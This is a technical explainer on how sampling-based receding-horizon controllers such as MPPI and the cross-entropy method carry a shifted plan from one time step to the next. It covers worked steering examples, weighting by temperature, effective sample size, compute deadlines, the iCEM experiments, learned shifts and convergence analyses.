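# Warm-starting and plan shifting in sampling-based receding-horizon control

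## How a sampling planner chooses its next action

Receding-horizon control, or model predictive control (MPC), controls a machine by planning a short stretch ahead, carrying out only the first action of the plan, and then planning again. Engineers use it on machines that keep moving while their computers calculate, such as racing cars, legged robots and quadrotors. Some of these controllers plan by sampling. They draw many random action sequences, simulate each one, and combine the better ones into a plan. Two sampling methods, model predictive path integral control (MPPI) and the cross-entropy method (CEM), come up repeatedly below.

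A sampling planner usually starts each new search from the previous plan, shifted forward by one step. Engineers call this a warm start. It saves computation and links each search to the ones before it, so a series of short searches behaves in some ways like one long search.

### The receding-horizon loop

As a car approaches a left-hand bend, its controller measures the car's state x at each time step, including position, heading, speed and whatever else the prediction needs. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, used seven state variables for a 1:5-scale car on a dirt track, including roll and sideways velocity. The controller also has a model, a function f that predicts the next state from the present state and an action u, so that xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ). For the dirt-track car, an action consisted of steering and throttle inputs, and the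 team fitted the model to thirty minutes of human driving.

The planner looks H steps ahead, where H is the horizon. A plan U is a list of H actions. Simulating U with the model, which is called a rollout, gives a predicted trajectory. A cost function assigns the trajectory a single number J(U), which might be large if the car leaves the track and smaller if it drives too slowly. The planner looks for a U with low cost. The controller then applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again over a horizon that ends one step later.

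The planner discards most of each plan because the later actions rest on predictions that the next measurement may overturn. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) gives the example of a cart braking before a moving wall. If a new measurement puts the wall closer than forecast, the next plan may have the cart brake earlier. But replanning cannot make up for a horizon that is too short. Stopping from speed v with maximum braking a takes a distance of v²/2a, so a car at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop. At that speed, a half-second horizon covers at most 5 m, so a blocked road beyond a bend would enter the plan too late for the car to stop, however often the planner runs.

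The loop combines selection and control, which Abram Demski distinguishes in the essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any candidate in its search space and gets feedback on each one, and only its final output matters. A control process follows one path, and every choice along the way matters. When the planner simulates a thousand ways round the bend, that looks like selection. It then drives round the bend once, which is control.

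### One step of MPPI

Random shooting, the simplest sampling planner, simulates many randomly drawn action sequences and keeps the best one. This can work with enough hardware. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle controller that takes the best of 204,288 samples for each planning problem. But Honda (2025) points out in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the input. MPPI makes better use of a batch by averaging its samples instead of keeping only one.

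One MPPI step goes like this:

1. Draw K action sequences from a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ). The centre μ is itself a full sequence of H actions.
2. Roll out each sequence Uₖ through the model and record its cost Jₖ.
3. Give each sequence the weight wₖ = exp(−Jₖ/λ) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(−J/λ) over all K sequences, so that the weights add up to one.
4. Take the weighted average of the sequences as the new plan, and apply its first action.

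The distribution in the first step is called the proposal. Ito, Honda and Wasa (2026) call its spread Σ the exploration covariance in *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*. The larger Σ is, the farther candidates tend to fall from the proposal's centre. Before it has made any plan, the planner can draw from the base proposal, a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on any planning. This is usually N(0, Σ), Gaussian noise around zero control, but it can also be noise around a default policy.

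The number λ is the temperature, and it sets how sharply the weights fall as cost rises. (Williams and colleagues call the same λ the "inverse temperature", which can confuse anyone reading the papers side by side.)

Suppose the car's throttle stays fixed and the horizon is three steps. The planner draws four steering sequences from a base proposal centred on straight ahead, with a standard deviation of 4 degrees at each step. The costs below are invented for illustration.

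| Candidate | Steering, degrees left | Cost | Weight, λ = 0.2 | Weight, λ = 1 | Weight, λ = 10 | CEM weight, two elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.662 | 0.300 | 0.5 |
| B | 0, 6, 4 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.244 | 0.272 | 0.5 |
| C | 4, 0, 2 | 3 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.246 | 0 |
| D | −2, −2, 0 | 6 | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.182 | 0 |

At λ = 1, the planner subtracts the lowest cost from each cost to get 0, 1, 2 and 5. It exponentiates the negatives of these gaps to get 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.007, then divides each by their sum, 1.51, to get the weights. Subtracting the lowest cost doesn't change the weights, but Williams and colleagues do it because otherwise every weight can round down to zero when all the rollouts have high costs. The first steering angle of the new plan is then 0.662 × 2 + 0.244 × 0 + 0.090 × 4 + 0.004 × (−2), or about 1.7 degrees. The same sum for the other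 two steps gives 4.1 and 5.1. The new plan is therefore (1.7, 4.1, 5.1), a gradual turn into the bend, and the car steers 1.7 degrees left.

At λ = 0.2, the planner's result would have been almost identical to candidate A. At λ = 10, even candidate D, which steers away from the bend, would have received 18% of the weight.

### One step of the cross-entropy method

CEM uses the same draws and costs but combines them with a cruder rule. It ranks the candidates and keeps a fixed number of the lowest-cost ones, called the elites. It fits a new Gaussian to the elites, using their mean as the new centre and their variance as the new spread, then draws from it and repeats. *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues, 2020) starts from a plain version of CEM in which the controller executes the first action of the mean sequence after the last round.

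With two elites, the planner in the example keeps A and B. Their mean is (1, 5, 5), and their standard deviation is 1 degree at every step, down from 4. The second round therefore samples from a much smaller region. An early turn-in like C's 4 degrees is now three standard deviations from the mean, so the planner will rarely sample it again. With so few elites, much of this narrowing is due to chance. Pinneri and colleagues mention a standard remedy, which is to blend the old mean into the new one because the planner must estimate many parameters from a small elite set.

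The table shows two differences between CEM and MPPI. CEM gives A and B equal influence even though B's cost is twice A's, while MPPI at λ = 1 gives A nearly three times the weight of B. CEM also changes both the spread and the centre, whereas standard MPPI moves only the centre. However, a CEM controller can also keep the spread fixed. Williams and colleagues held the covariance constant in the CEM controller they built for their car because it otherwise shrank quickly once the search had settled on a good trajectory, and in a changing environment a good plan can turn bad within a few time steps.

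Both methods also produce a plan that no rollout has tested: neither (1.7, 4.1, 5.1) nor (1, 5, 5) is among the four candidates. Averages of good plans are often good, but this isn't guaranteed. In their improved version of CEM, Pinneri and colleagues execute the first action of the best sequence evaluated, and they add the mean to the last round's candidates so that its cost is evaluated too.

### KL divergence and effective sample size

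The KL divergence is the usual measure of how far the planner has moved from its starting distribution. For two distributions q and p over action sequences, KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log(q(U)/p(U)) over sequences U drawn from q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p are identical, but it is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance.

For two Gaussians with the same covariance Σ and different centres μ and ν, the formula reduces to

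KL = ½ (μ − ν)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − ν).

When the steps are independent, as in the example, the divergence is half the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. Moving the centre from (0, 0, 0) to (1.7, 4.1, 5.1) with a standard deviation of 4 degrees gives about 1.4 nats. A sequence drawn from the new distribution is then typically about four times as probable under it as under the base proposal, since e to the power 1.4 is roughly 4. With a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the same shift would give 5.7 nats, so a divergence in nats is hard to interpret without knowing Σ.

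KL divergence also explains where MPPI's exponential weights come from. Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*, start from a trade-off: given a proposal p, find the distribution q that minimizes

(average cost under q) + λ · KL(q ‖ p).

The unique solution is q(U) = p(U) exp(−J(U)/λ) / Z, where Z is again a normalizing constant. The temperature λ is therefore the penalty, in units of cost, for each nat of divergence from p. In the table's example, assume that λ = 1 and that p gives each of the four candidates a probability of 1/4. Equal weights then have an average cost of 3.0 and no divergence. Putting all the weight on A lowers the cost to 1.0 but adds a divergence of log 4, about 1.39 nats, for a total of 2.39. The MPPI weights have an average cost of 1.45 and a divergence of 0.53 nats, and their total of 1.97 (each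 figure is rounded separately) is the lowest that any weights can reach. When the planner samples from a proposal other than the base proposal, it can correct the weights so that the penalty still measures divergence from the base.

A low temperature has another price, which has to do with luck. If nearly all the weight falls on one sample, the average is an average in name only. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this. It is one divided by the sum of the squared weights:

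ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + …).

*Laguerre-MPPI* (2026) notes that the ESS equals the number of samples when all the weights are equal and falls to 1 when one sample has all the weight. In the table, it is 1.01 at λ = 0.2, 1.98 at λ = 1 and 3.88 at λ = 10. Ito and colleagues divide the ESS by the batch size K to get the effective fraction of the batch.

That fraction can be tiny. *Variance-Reduced Model Predictive Path Integral via Quadratic Model Approximation* (2026) reports an effective sample size (ESS) of 1.1 for ordinary MPPI with 100 samples and λ = 0.1 on a two-dimensional test problem shaped like a narrow valley. Such a planner is close to random shooting, and a new set of random numbers could give quite a different plan. Honda suggests monitoring the ESS while the controller runs and adjusting the number of samples accordingly.

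### Why there is time for only a few updates

One could cure much of this by running many rounds at every step until the plan stopped changing. The clock forbids it. For a simple controller, Lee writes the constraint as

T_est + T_solve + T_comm < h − T_margin,

where h is the time between actions and the other terms are the times for estimating the state, solving the planning problem and sending the command, plus a reserve. Meeting this on average isn't enough, because a late plan answers a state that the car has already left. At 10 m/s, a delay of a tenth of a second is a metre of road.

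Rollouts take up nearly all the solving time. One batch requires K × H model calls. Williams and colleagues calculate that running 1,200 rollouts of 2.5 seconds each, at 40 plans per second, takes about 4.8 million model calls every second. A graphics processor can handle this because the rollouts in a batch are independent and can run in parallel. Successive rounds must run in order because the second round needs a centre computed in the first. Once every rollout has its own thread, adding processors doesn't reduce the solving time.

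Wang and colleagues timed planning with one and five rounds of sampling on a simulated quadruped that needed a new action every 0.02 seconds. One round of 1,024 rollouts took 0.032 seconds on a desktop graphics card, which was already too slow, and a method with five rounds took 0.137 seconds. The extra rounds improved tracking of a 1.5 m/s target speed, raising the robot's average from 1.01 m/s to 1.32 m/s, but a real robot can't wait for its controller as a simulator can. Another legged-robot planner, in *Recovery-Guided Model-Based Diffusion for Safety-Critical Legged Locomotion* (2026), met the same 0.02-second limit on average, at 0.01875 seconds, by cutting down to a single round of 512 samples. Its performance suffered, and at five steps of the manoeuvre it had no feasible candidate.

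The time limit constrains CEM more because CEM samples in repeated rounds. Pinneri and colleagues ran between two and ten rounds per step, depending on the sampling budget. With a total of 100 trajectories per step on 32 processor threads, their improved version took 0.027 seconds for a simulated running robot with a 0.05-second control interval. With 300 trajectories, it took 0.066 seconds and missed the deadline. For a simulated humanoid with a 0.015-second interval, it missed the deadline even with 100 trajectories.

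Strictly speaking, the planner runs short of fresh rollouts. Wang and colleagues also built planners that take 100 small optimization steps on one batch of simulated trajectories. These drove the quadruped at about 1.28 m/s and took 0.033 seconds per plan, barely longer than a single ordinary MPPI update. That refinement is recent, though, and MPPI usually makes one update per time step before the car has to act.

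So the planner acts on an unfinished search. In the example, it has simulated four candidates, moved its plan from straight ahead to (1.7, 4.1, 5.1), and steered 1.7 degrees left. The car has now moved forward, and the controller must choose where to start its next search. It still has the 4.1 and the 5.1, which it worked out for the stretch of road the car is entering. It could discard them and draw from the base proposal again, as plain CEM does when it resets its mean to zero at every time step, but it would then have only one more brief search in which to rediscover the bend.

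## What is carried from one step to the next

After executing the first action of a plan, most planners keep the remaining actions, shift them one step earlier, and centre the next batch of samples on the shifted sequence, called the carried plan. In a fresh start, the search begins instead from the base proposal, which does not depend on the previous plan.

### The shift

Call the optimized plan (u₁, u₂, …, u_H). The shift has three steps:

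1. Drop u₁, which the machine has just executed.
2. Move every other action forward one place, so that u₂ comes first.
3. Put some value ū in the last place, which gives (u₂, u₃, …, u_H, ū).

After the shift, each remaining action is still assigned to the time for which it was planned. The planner chose a steering angle of 4.1 degrees for the stretch of road that the car is now entering, and the shifted plan still uses that angle there. Only the last entry is new, because it covers a time step beyond the end of the previous plan.

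Shifting the plan forward leaves its last step empty, and there are several common ways to fill it. *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck, 2025) gives zero and a repeat of the last optimized action as the frequent choices. *Learning Sampling Distributions for Model Predictive Control* (Sacks and Boots, 2022) mentions zero or a random action. *Deep Model Predictive Optimization* (Sacks, Rana and colleagues, 2023) leaves the value as a setting for the engineer. A nonzero default makes sense for some machines. For example, if a quadrotor's commands include thrust, it would fall at zero, so the thrust that holds it in a hover is a better guess.

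This example compares the two main rules using a four-step horizon and a plan of (2, 4, 5, 6) degrees left. The road keeps bending, so the best angle for the new last step is about 6 degrees. The updated angles in the third row are invented, but one brief search might give similar results.

| | Fill with zero | Repeat the last action |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized plan | 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| Carried plan after the car steers 2 degrees | 4, 5, 6, 0 | 4, 5, 6, 6 |
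| Plan after the next update | 4.1, 5.2, 5.8, 3.1 | 4.1, 5.2, 5.9, 5.9 |
| Carried plan after the car steers 4.1 degrees | 5.2, 5.8, 3.1, 0 | 5.2, 5.9, 5.9, 5.9 |

With zero filling, the search must move the last angle by 6 degrees. That is 1.5 standard deviations if the spread is still 4 degrees, or about 1.1 nats for that one angle. The first update moves it roughly halfway. Repeating the last action starts the angle at the right value. If the road had straightened after the fourth step, zero would have been the better guess, and repeating the last action would have left the search with 6 degrees to correct.

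A poor guess usually does little harm at first. The last action affects only the last predicted state, so it changes the cost of a rollout less than an early action does, and the car won't execute it for some time. In a four-step plan with one update per time step, an action gets four updates between entering at the back and leaving at the front. On the dirt-track car that Williams and colleagues built, each action could get a hundred. With a fresh start and one update per step, an action gets a single update. (The filling rule also affects how far the plan can drift from the base proposal over many steps.)

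### The centre and the spread

Planners usually carry over only the centre of the proposal distribution and start each time step with the original spread. Standard MPPI does not need to reset the spread, because its update never changes it.

In CEM, resetting the spread matters because several rounds of refitting leave it small. Pinneri and colleagues, writing in 2020, describe the standard version for control, which already started each time step with the shifted mean and the original, wide standard deviation.

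Carrying over the mean but resetting the spread keeps the search centred on the previous plan while still allowing large changes. In the earlier steering example, the two elites had a standard deviation of 1 degree, down from 4. Suppose an obstacle appears and the car needs to steer 8 degrees away from the carried plan. With the spread reset to 4 degrees, that angle is two standard deviations from the centre, and about one sample in forty-four will go at least that far in the right direction. If the planner had kept the spread of 1 degree, the angle would be eight standard deviations away, and the planner would almost never sample it.

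Standard MPPI carries only the mean, but some versions also adapt their spread, so one has to check the particular implementation. The version Sacks and colleagues use updates a covariance matrix for every step of the plan and shifts those matrices forward along with the mean. It blends each new estimate with the old one, which slows the narrowing of the spread when the blending step is small.

### Carrying whole sequences

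Even a planner that shifts its mean throws away most of what it simulates. Pinneri and colleagues calculated that CEM, using an earlier planner's settings, discarded about 55,000 actions at every time step. Their improved version, iCEM, reuses some of this work by carrying over sampled sequences as well as the mean.

At the end of a time step, iCEM takes 30% of the final elites, shifts each one forward and gives it a random last action. For the mean, it repeats the last action instead. The shifted elites join the first batch of new samples at the next time step. The planner simulates them again from the car's new state and ranks them with the new samples, so they remain elites only if they rank high enough again. iCEM also reuses 30% of the elites from one round to the next within a time step.

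Pinneri and colleagues worry that carrying over all the old elites would shrink the variance drastically, because they would dominate the first ranking. The old elites have already survived several rounds of selection, so they tend to score better than new samples, and they lie close together. With forty new samples, ten old elites and ten places in the next elite set, the old elites could fill every place. CEM would then fit its new Gaussian to them and get back roughly the narrow spread it had just reset. Carrying over only three of the ten leaves at least seven places for new samples.

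Carrying elite sequences forward can also preserve distinct routes that averaging would lose. If one elite passes an obstacle on the left and another passes it on the right, their mean may run straight into it. Kept as separate sequences, both routes remain available for the next ranking. This preserves alternatives only to a limited extent, because the Gaussian that CEM fits afterwards still has a single centre.

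### A planner that starts afresh

PlaNet, a planner that learns a model of its surroundings from camera images, carries no plan from one step to the next. In *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) use CEM to search for an action sequence, starting from zero mean and unit variance, and they reset the search to that starting point after each new observation. They do this "to avoid local optima", which are plans that no small change would improve even though a very different plan would be better. They don't argue for this reason at that point in the paper, but local optima are a natural concern when each search starts where the last one ended.

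PlaNet discards only its plan between steps. It keeps an estimate of the state, based on past images and actions, and updates it at every step because a single image doesn't show everything about the state.

Forgetting the plan after each time step means the planner needs many rollouts to find it again. Pinneri and colleagues later rebuilt PlaNet with its original settings, which gave the planner ten rounds of 1,000 sequences at each step. Those 10,000 rollouts are enough to find a plan from scratch every time, but a hundred may not be.

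### The iCEM experiments

Pinneri and colleagues tested iCEM in 2020 on six simulated tasks, with budgets from 50 to 4,000 rollouts per time step and a horizon of 30. A two-legged "half-cheetah" had to run as fast as possible, a humanoid had to stand up from the floor, and a robot arm had to move a box to a target. A simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom had to open a door (in two versions of the task) and carry a ball to a target. The planners used the simulator itself as their model, so prediction errors did not affect the results. The comparison below is with the standard CEM for control, which shifts its mean. Each figure comes from 50 runs, or 100 for the box task.

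| Task and measure | iCEM, 100 rollouts | Standard CEM, 100 rollouts | iCEM, 500 rollouts | Standard CEM, 500 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, total reward | 5,236 | 699 | 8,756 | 5,059 |
| Humanoid stand-up, total reward | 368,000 | 155,000 | 416,000 | 164,000 |
| Box (Fetch pick-and-place), success rate | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Door, success rate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
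| Door with sparse reward, success rate | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Ball, success rate | 0.90 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.62 |

In the ordinary door task, the hand earns reward for getting closer to the handle, and both the standard planner and iCEM always succeed. The sparse version removes that reward, so the hand earns nothing until the door starts to open. The standard planner then fails every time, even with 500 rollouts. It needed roughly 985 rollouts to reach a success rate of 0.86, which iCEM reached with about 45.

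The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warm starts, because both planners carry the mean from one step to the next. iCEM also carries elites, but it differs from the standard planner in other ways too. It executes the first action of the best sequence instead of the mean's, and it handles action limits differently. It also shrinks its batches from round to round, which at a budget of 100 gives it three rounds instead of the standard planner's two.

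iCEM's most important change is to the sampling noise. Ordinary CEM draws the random part of each action independently, so pushes in opposite directions tend to cancel and the hand stays near where it started. iCEM draws noise that varies slowly over the plan, so a sampled sequence pushes in one direction for a while and is far more likely to bring the hand to the door handle by chance. This change alone could explain much of the gap on a sparse-reward task.

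Pinneri and colleagues tested each feature by adding it alone to the standard planner and by removing it alone from iCEM. The slowly varying noise consistently had a large effect. Reusing elites between rounds, carrying elites between time steps and executing the best action came next, and only the full combination reached the best performance. The features mattered most at low budgets. On the box task, where the arm gets no useful signal until it moves the box, the noise and the two kinds of elite reuse were the most important. A likely reason is that if one rollout in a batch happens to move the box, a planner that keeps that sequence can build on it, while averaging may dilute it.

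So the ablation supports carrying over some elites in addition to a shifted mean. It doesn't measure the benefit of the shifted mean itself, because both planners always use one.

In a smaller set of experiments that comes closer to that question, Pinneri and colleagues also ran the rebuilt PlaNet with three planners: its own fresh-start CEM with 10,000 rollouts per step, the same planner with 366, and iCEM with 366. With 366 rollouts each, iCEM had the higher average reward on all six tasks. It scored 865 to the fresh-start planner's 710 on a walking task, and 532 to 448 on a running task. With 10,000 rollouts, the fresh-start planner scored higher than iCEM on both, with 941 and 680. One would expect this pattern if a carried plan substitutes for computation. But the result is suggestive at best, because iCEM also included its other changes and each planner collected the data that trained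 its own model. There were also only three training runs per planner, and the scores varied a good deal (the iCEM figure for running has a standard deviation of 135).

### What recent planners keep

Despite these gaps in the evidence, planners from 2025 and 2026 use both the shifted mean and iCEM's memory, mostly as a matter of course. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that faces a series of tasks and keeps refining a single world model. It plans using CEM with a shifted mean and the noise and memory from iCEM. They justify the shift by arguing that the controller executes only one action and would otherwise waste the remaining H − 1.

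Walker and colleagues replaced CEM's random samples with precomputed ones that cover the space more evenly. To test this, they gave their planner and iCEM the same warm start, consisting of the shifted mean and 30% of the elites, so that only the sampling differed.

MPPI planners have adopted the same practices from CEM, so what a planner carries between steps no longer depends much on which of the two families it belongs to. *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (Walker, Reith-Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that weights its samples exponentially, as MPPI does, but runs three rounds per time step. It carries over the mean and the three best sequences, repeats the last action of each to fill the gap, and resets the spread to its initial value. This is almost exactly what iCEM carries, except for the repeated action at the end of the saved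 sequences.

### Learning a better shift

The plain shift is crude because it moves every plan forward in the same way, regardless of the plan's actions or what usually happens to the machine. Sacks and Boots treat the shift as a prediction of the next step's best plan, and they trained a neural network to make that prediction.

There was also a practical reason to learn the shift. The planner samples a list of hidden numbers from a Gaussian, and a second network, a normalizing flow, converts the whole list into a sequence of actions. The conversion is reversible, and the flow is trained to turn ordinary Gaussian samples into useful manoeuvres. Each hidden number can affect the whole action sequence, so the planner can't move the plan forward by dropping the first number and adding a new one at the end. Instead, it uses the learned shift to get from the Gaussian's old centre to the new one.

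Sacks and Boots tested the learned shift on a simulated seven-joint arm reaching for a target. They replaced it with the plain shift, which converts the hidden centre into actions, moves them forward, and converts the result back. The arm performed worse. They then retrained the flow from scratch with the plain shift so that it could adapt, and the arm performed worse still. This is a cleaner test than the iCEM comparison because it changes little besides the warm start, but it doesn't compare either warm start with a fresh start. Sacks and Boots still used the plain shift to move the previous plan forward and added the result to each new set of samples, because this sped up training and slightly improved performance.

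The learned shift works only for the horizon and number of controls it was trained on, and a new robot needs a new one. Giving the shift network extra information about the surroundings, such as obstacle positions, consistently worsened performance in the navigation tasks. The flow itself adds computing time, about 1.6 times the ordinary MPPI time for navigation and 1.9 times for the arm.

Sacks and colleagues took a more cautious approach with a small quadrotor. Their planner first performs the plain shift, and a network then corrects the result by adding an offset to each action in the mean and rescaling the spread. The corrections are close to zero when training starts, so the controller begins as ordinary MPPI with an ordinary warm start and learns to depart from it. A second network corrects the MPPI update in a similar way.

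The real quadrotor had to follow zigzag paths too sharp for it to fly exactly. Ordinary MPPI consistently crashed with 512 samples or fewer, while the learned version stayed in the air with 64. When the task also required half-turns at each corner, the learned version with 256 samples beat the best MPPI controller, which used 4,096, by more than 27%. Sacks and colleagues trained the two networks together and report only the combined effect, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the better shift.

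This correction is also limited because the shift network receives the old plan but not the quadrotor's current state. If a gust has just pushed the quadrotor off course, the network produces the same carried plan as in still air. Training can adapt the network to the kinds of disturbance that occurred in training, but the planner has to account for the actual gust through its new rollouts.

### Replacing the carried plan

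A network that takes the current state as input can remove the need for a shift. In *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control*, Le, Tumu and Mangharam (2026) trained a network to produce the centre and spread of the proposal from the state and the target. Their method, Step-MPPI, samples only the next action, simulates one step ahead, and averages the samples with the usual exponential weights. This leaves no plan to carry to the next step. The same state and target give the same proposal, regardless of the previous plan.

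As the blocked-road example showed, a controller that looks only one step ahead would normally drive badly. Step-MPPI compensates by training on simulated runs of 20 or 40 steps, which adjusts the network, the temperature and the weights in the one-step cost so that one-step choices add up to good long runs. This training, completed before the machine starts moving, does the work that a warm-started planner spreads over successive time steps.

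In simulation, a four-legged robot using Step-MPPI reached its goal in all 100 trials with 512 samples per step, while ordinary MPPI succeeded in 83 with 16,384 samples. Step-MPPI took 4.3 milliseconds per step, compared with 15.1 for MPPI. A network that chose the action directly, with no sampling afterwards, succeeded in 95 trials.

The difference between the direct network and Step-MPPI was larger under conditions unlike those in training. In a second test, the controllers regulated traffic between the districts of a city. Under conditions like those in training, the direct network left 133 vehicles in the streets at the end, Step-MPPI left 157, and ordinary MPPI left 10,533. When Le and colleagues started the simulation with heavier traffic than the networks had trained on, the direct network left 9,782 vehicles and Step-MPPI left 687, so even a one-step search could apparently correct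 much of what the network got wrong.

These figures show that a sampling planner can perform well without carrying anything forward if someone has trained a network for the task in advance. They don't show that a learned proposal beats a carried plan, because Step-MPPI also changes the horizon, the cost weights and the temperature. A planner without such a network has to find good starting points while the machine is running, and its own last plan is the one that takes the least computation to obtain.

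## Each update as one step of a local search

An MPPI planner averages a batch of 1,200 rollouts into a single sequence of actions and discards the samples. It then shifts that sequence and draws the next 1,200 samples around it, so they fall in nearly the same place as the previous batch. At any given step of the plan, only about three of the 1,200 will lie more than three standard deviations from the carried-over action.

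In each batch, the controller therefore compares the carried plan with its neighbours, and the weighted average moves the centre toward those with lower cost. The next batch repeats this from the new centre. This is local search, which improves one candidate through a series of small changes instead of comparing candidates from the whole space. The search is still local when the sampling is random, because the samples mainly show which way the cost falls near the current plan. Williams and colleagues regard sampling around the unexecuted part of the last plan as key to their controller's performance.

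### A partial step toward the best plan

For one kind of problem, the size of each step has an exact formula. Suppose the machine is linear and the cost is quadratic, so that

J(U) = (U − U\*)ᵀ M (U − U\*) + constant,

where U\* is the best plan from the present state. The matrix M is the curvature of the cost, which describes how steeply the cost rises as the plan departs from U\* in each direction. Ito and colleagues derive the MPPI update for this case with unlimited samples. The derivation has four steps:

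1. With unlimited samples, the weighted average is the mean of the distribution proportional to p(U) exp(−J(U)/λ), where p is the proposal N(μ, Σ).
2. Both factors have a Gaussian shape. The proposal has its centre at μ and inverse covariance Σ⁻¹. The cost factor has its centre at U\* and inverse covariance (2/λ)M.
3. Their product is also Gaussian, and its mean is the point U where the two pulls balance: Σ⁻¹(U − μ) + (2/λ)M(U − U\*) = 0.
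4. Multiplying by Σ and rearranging gives U − U\* = Γ(μ − U\*), with Γ = (I + (2/λ)ΣM)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

So Γ is the share of the old error that survives the update. Written as a step from the old plan, the same result is

new plan = old plan + (I − Γ)(optimum − old plan).

In a single direction, each update closes a fraction s/(1 + s) of the gap to the best plan, where s = 2mσ²/λ, m is the curvature, and σ is the standard deviation of the samples in that direction. Being one standard deviation away from the best plan adds mσ² to the cost, so s is twice that extra cost divided by λ. If a steering error of 4 degrees adds 0.5 to the cost, the standard deviation is 4 degrees, and λ is 1, then s = 1 and each update halves the gap. An angle that starts 6 degrees off will be 3 degrees off after one update and 1.5 after two.

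| s | Share of the gap closed by one update | Share left after ten updates | Updates until 1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 39% | 49 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| 9 | 90% | less than 0.0001% | 2 |

One plan usually contains directions of all three kinds. Steering a little further left at every step soon takes the car off the road, so the cost is steep in that direction and the planner corrects errors in it quickly. Alternating small turns to the left and right barely changes the car's path, so an error of that kind can persist through many updates.

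With a very small exploration covariance, Γ is close to the identity and the planner repeats its old plan almost unchanged, while a very large covariance makes Γ close to zero and takes the planner to the optimum in one update. The temperature matters only through the ratio Σ/λ, so halving λ has the same effect as doubling the covariance. With a finite batch, either change also leaves fewer samples with significant weight, which is why planners don't take the largest step. Over many time steps, Γ also affects how far the plan can drift from the base proposal.

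This formula assumes that the planner weights its samples by cost alone, so that λ penalizes only departure from the carried plan. A planner can instead correct the weights to refer to the base proposal. With unlimited samples, the corrected update gives the same answer wherever the samples are centred, so the search isn't local. Williams and colleagues note that apparent local optima under the corrected update come from insufficient sampling. A real batch never has enough samples to avoid this, so the search is local with or without the correction.

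### Descent on a smoothed cost

Most driving costs aren't quadratic. They may jump when a rollout touches a barrier, so they may not even have a slope. Fazlyab, Sharifi and Wang (2026), in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control as Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, show that MPPI still descends a slope, but on a smoothed version of the cost. For a proposal with centre μ, they define

F(μ) = −λ log E[exp(−J(U)/λ)],

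where E is the average over samples U from N(μ, Σ). Physicists call such a quantity a free energy. It is a kind of average cost near μ that leans toward the cheaper plans. If half the nearby plans cost 1 and half cost 3, their ordinary average is 2, while F is about 1.57 at λ = 1. F changes smoothly with μ even where J jumps, because moving the centre slightly changes only slightly how many samples land on each side of the jump.

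With unlimited samples, the MPPI update is exactly

new μ = μ − (1/λ) Σ ∇F(μ).

This is gradient descent with a preconditioner, a matrix that rescales the slope before each step. The preconditioner here is Σ/λ, so the planner moves further in directions where it samples more widely. It doesn't need to differentiate the model or the cost, because the weighted average minus the old centre equals the rescaled downhill slope.

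The same view suggests a step size η, which multiplies the move from the old centre to the weighted average. Ordinary MPPI has η = 1. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that each exact step lowers F, and that the slope eventually tends to zero, if

0 < η < 2/L.

L bounds the curvature of F, measured in units set by the preconditioner. It depends on how the spread of the weighted samples compares with the spread of the proposal. For a quadratic cost without constraints, L is the largest value of s/(1 + s) over all directions. This is always less than one, so the ordinary step is safe but often smaller than necessary. If L is 0.1, a single MPPI update closes at most a tenth of the gap to the minimum in any direction, and a step size of 10 would close the whole gap in the steepest direction. Fazlyab and colleagues found that the larger step converged faster in a small linear test problem.

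For general costs, they give a sufficient condition for η = 1, which is that the standard deviation of the samples exceeds about 29% of the diameter of the set of allowed plans in every direction. They read this as a design rule against sampling too narrowly, but for long plans the noise it requires is impractically large. With steering limited to 20 degrees either way and a plan of 100 steps, the allowed set has a diameter of 400 degrees, so the standard deviation would have to exceed about 115 degrees.

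The condition is also stricter than necessary, because it limits curvature in both directions when only upward curvature can make a downhill step overshoot. The upward curvature of F can't exceed one in these units, because the weighted samples can't have a negative variance. An exact unit step therefore can't raise F, whatever the covariance.

That guarantee covers only descent on F. The planner may still stop at a local minimum, and a finite batch of samples gives only a noisy and slightly biased estimate of the gradient.

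### What "semi-global" convergence leaves out

Yi and colleagues proved in 2024 that MPPI converges for quadratic costs with unlimited samples. Honda notes that the rate depends on the temperature and the covariance. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Fiedler and Borghi, 2026) covers a much wider range of costs. The cost can have several local minima, kinks and jumps, as long as it has one best plan and every plan some distance away is worse by a definite margin.

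Their main result is that, for any radius around the best plan, exact MPPI updates converge from every starting point within that radius if the temperature is low enough. The updates approach a fixed point near the best plan, and lowering the temperature brings that point closer to the plan. At a suitable temperature, each update at least halves the distance to the fixed point, so a plan 100 units away comes within one unit in at most seven updates.

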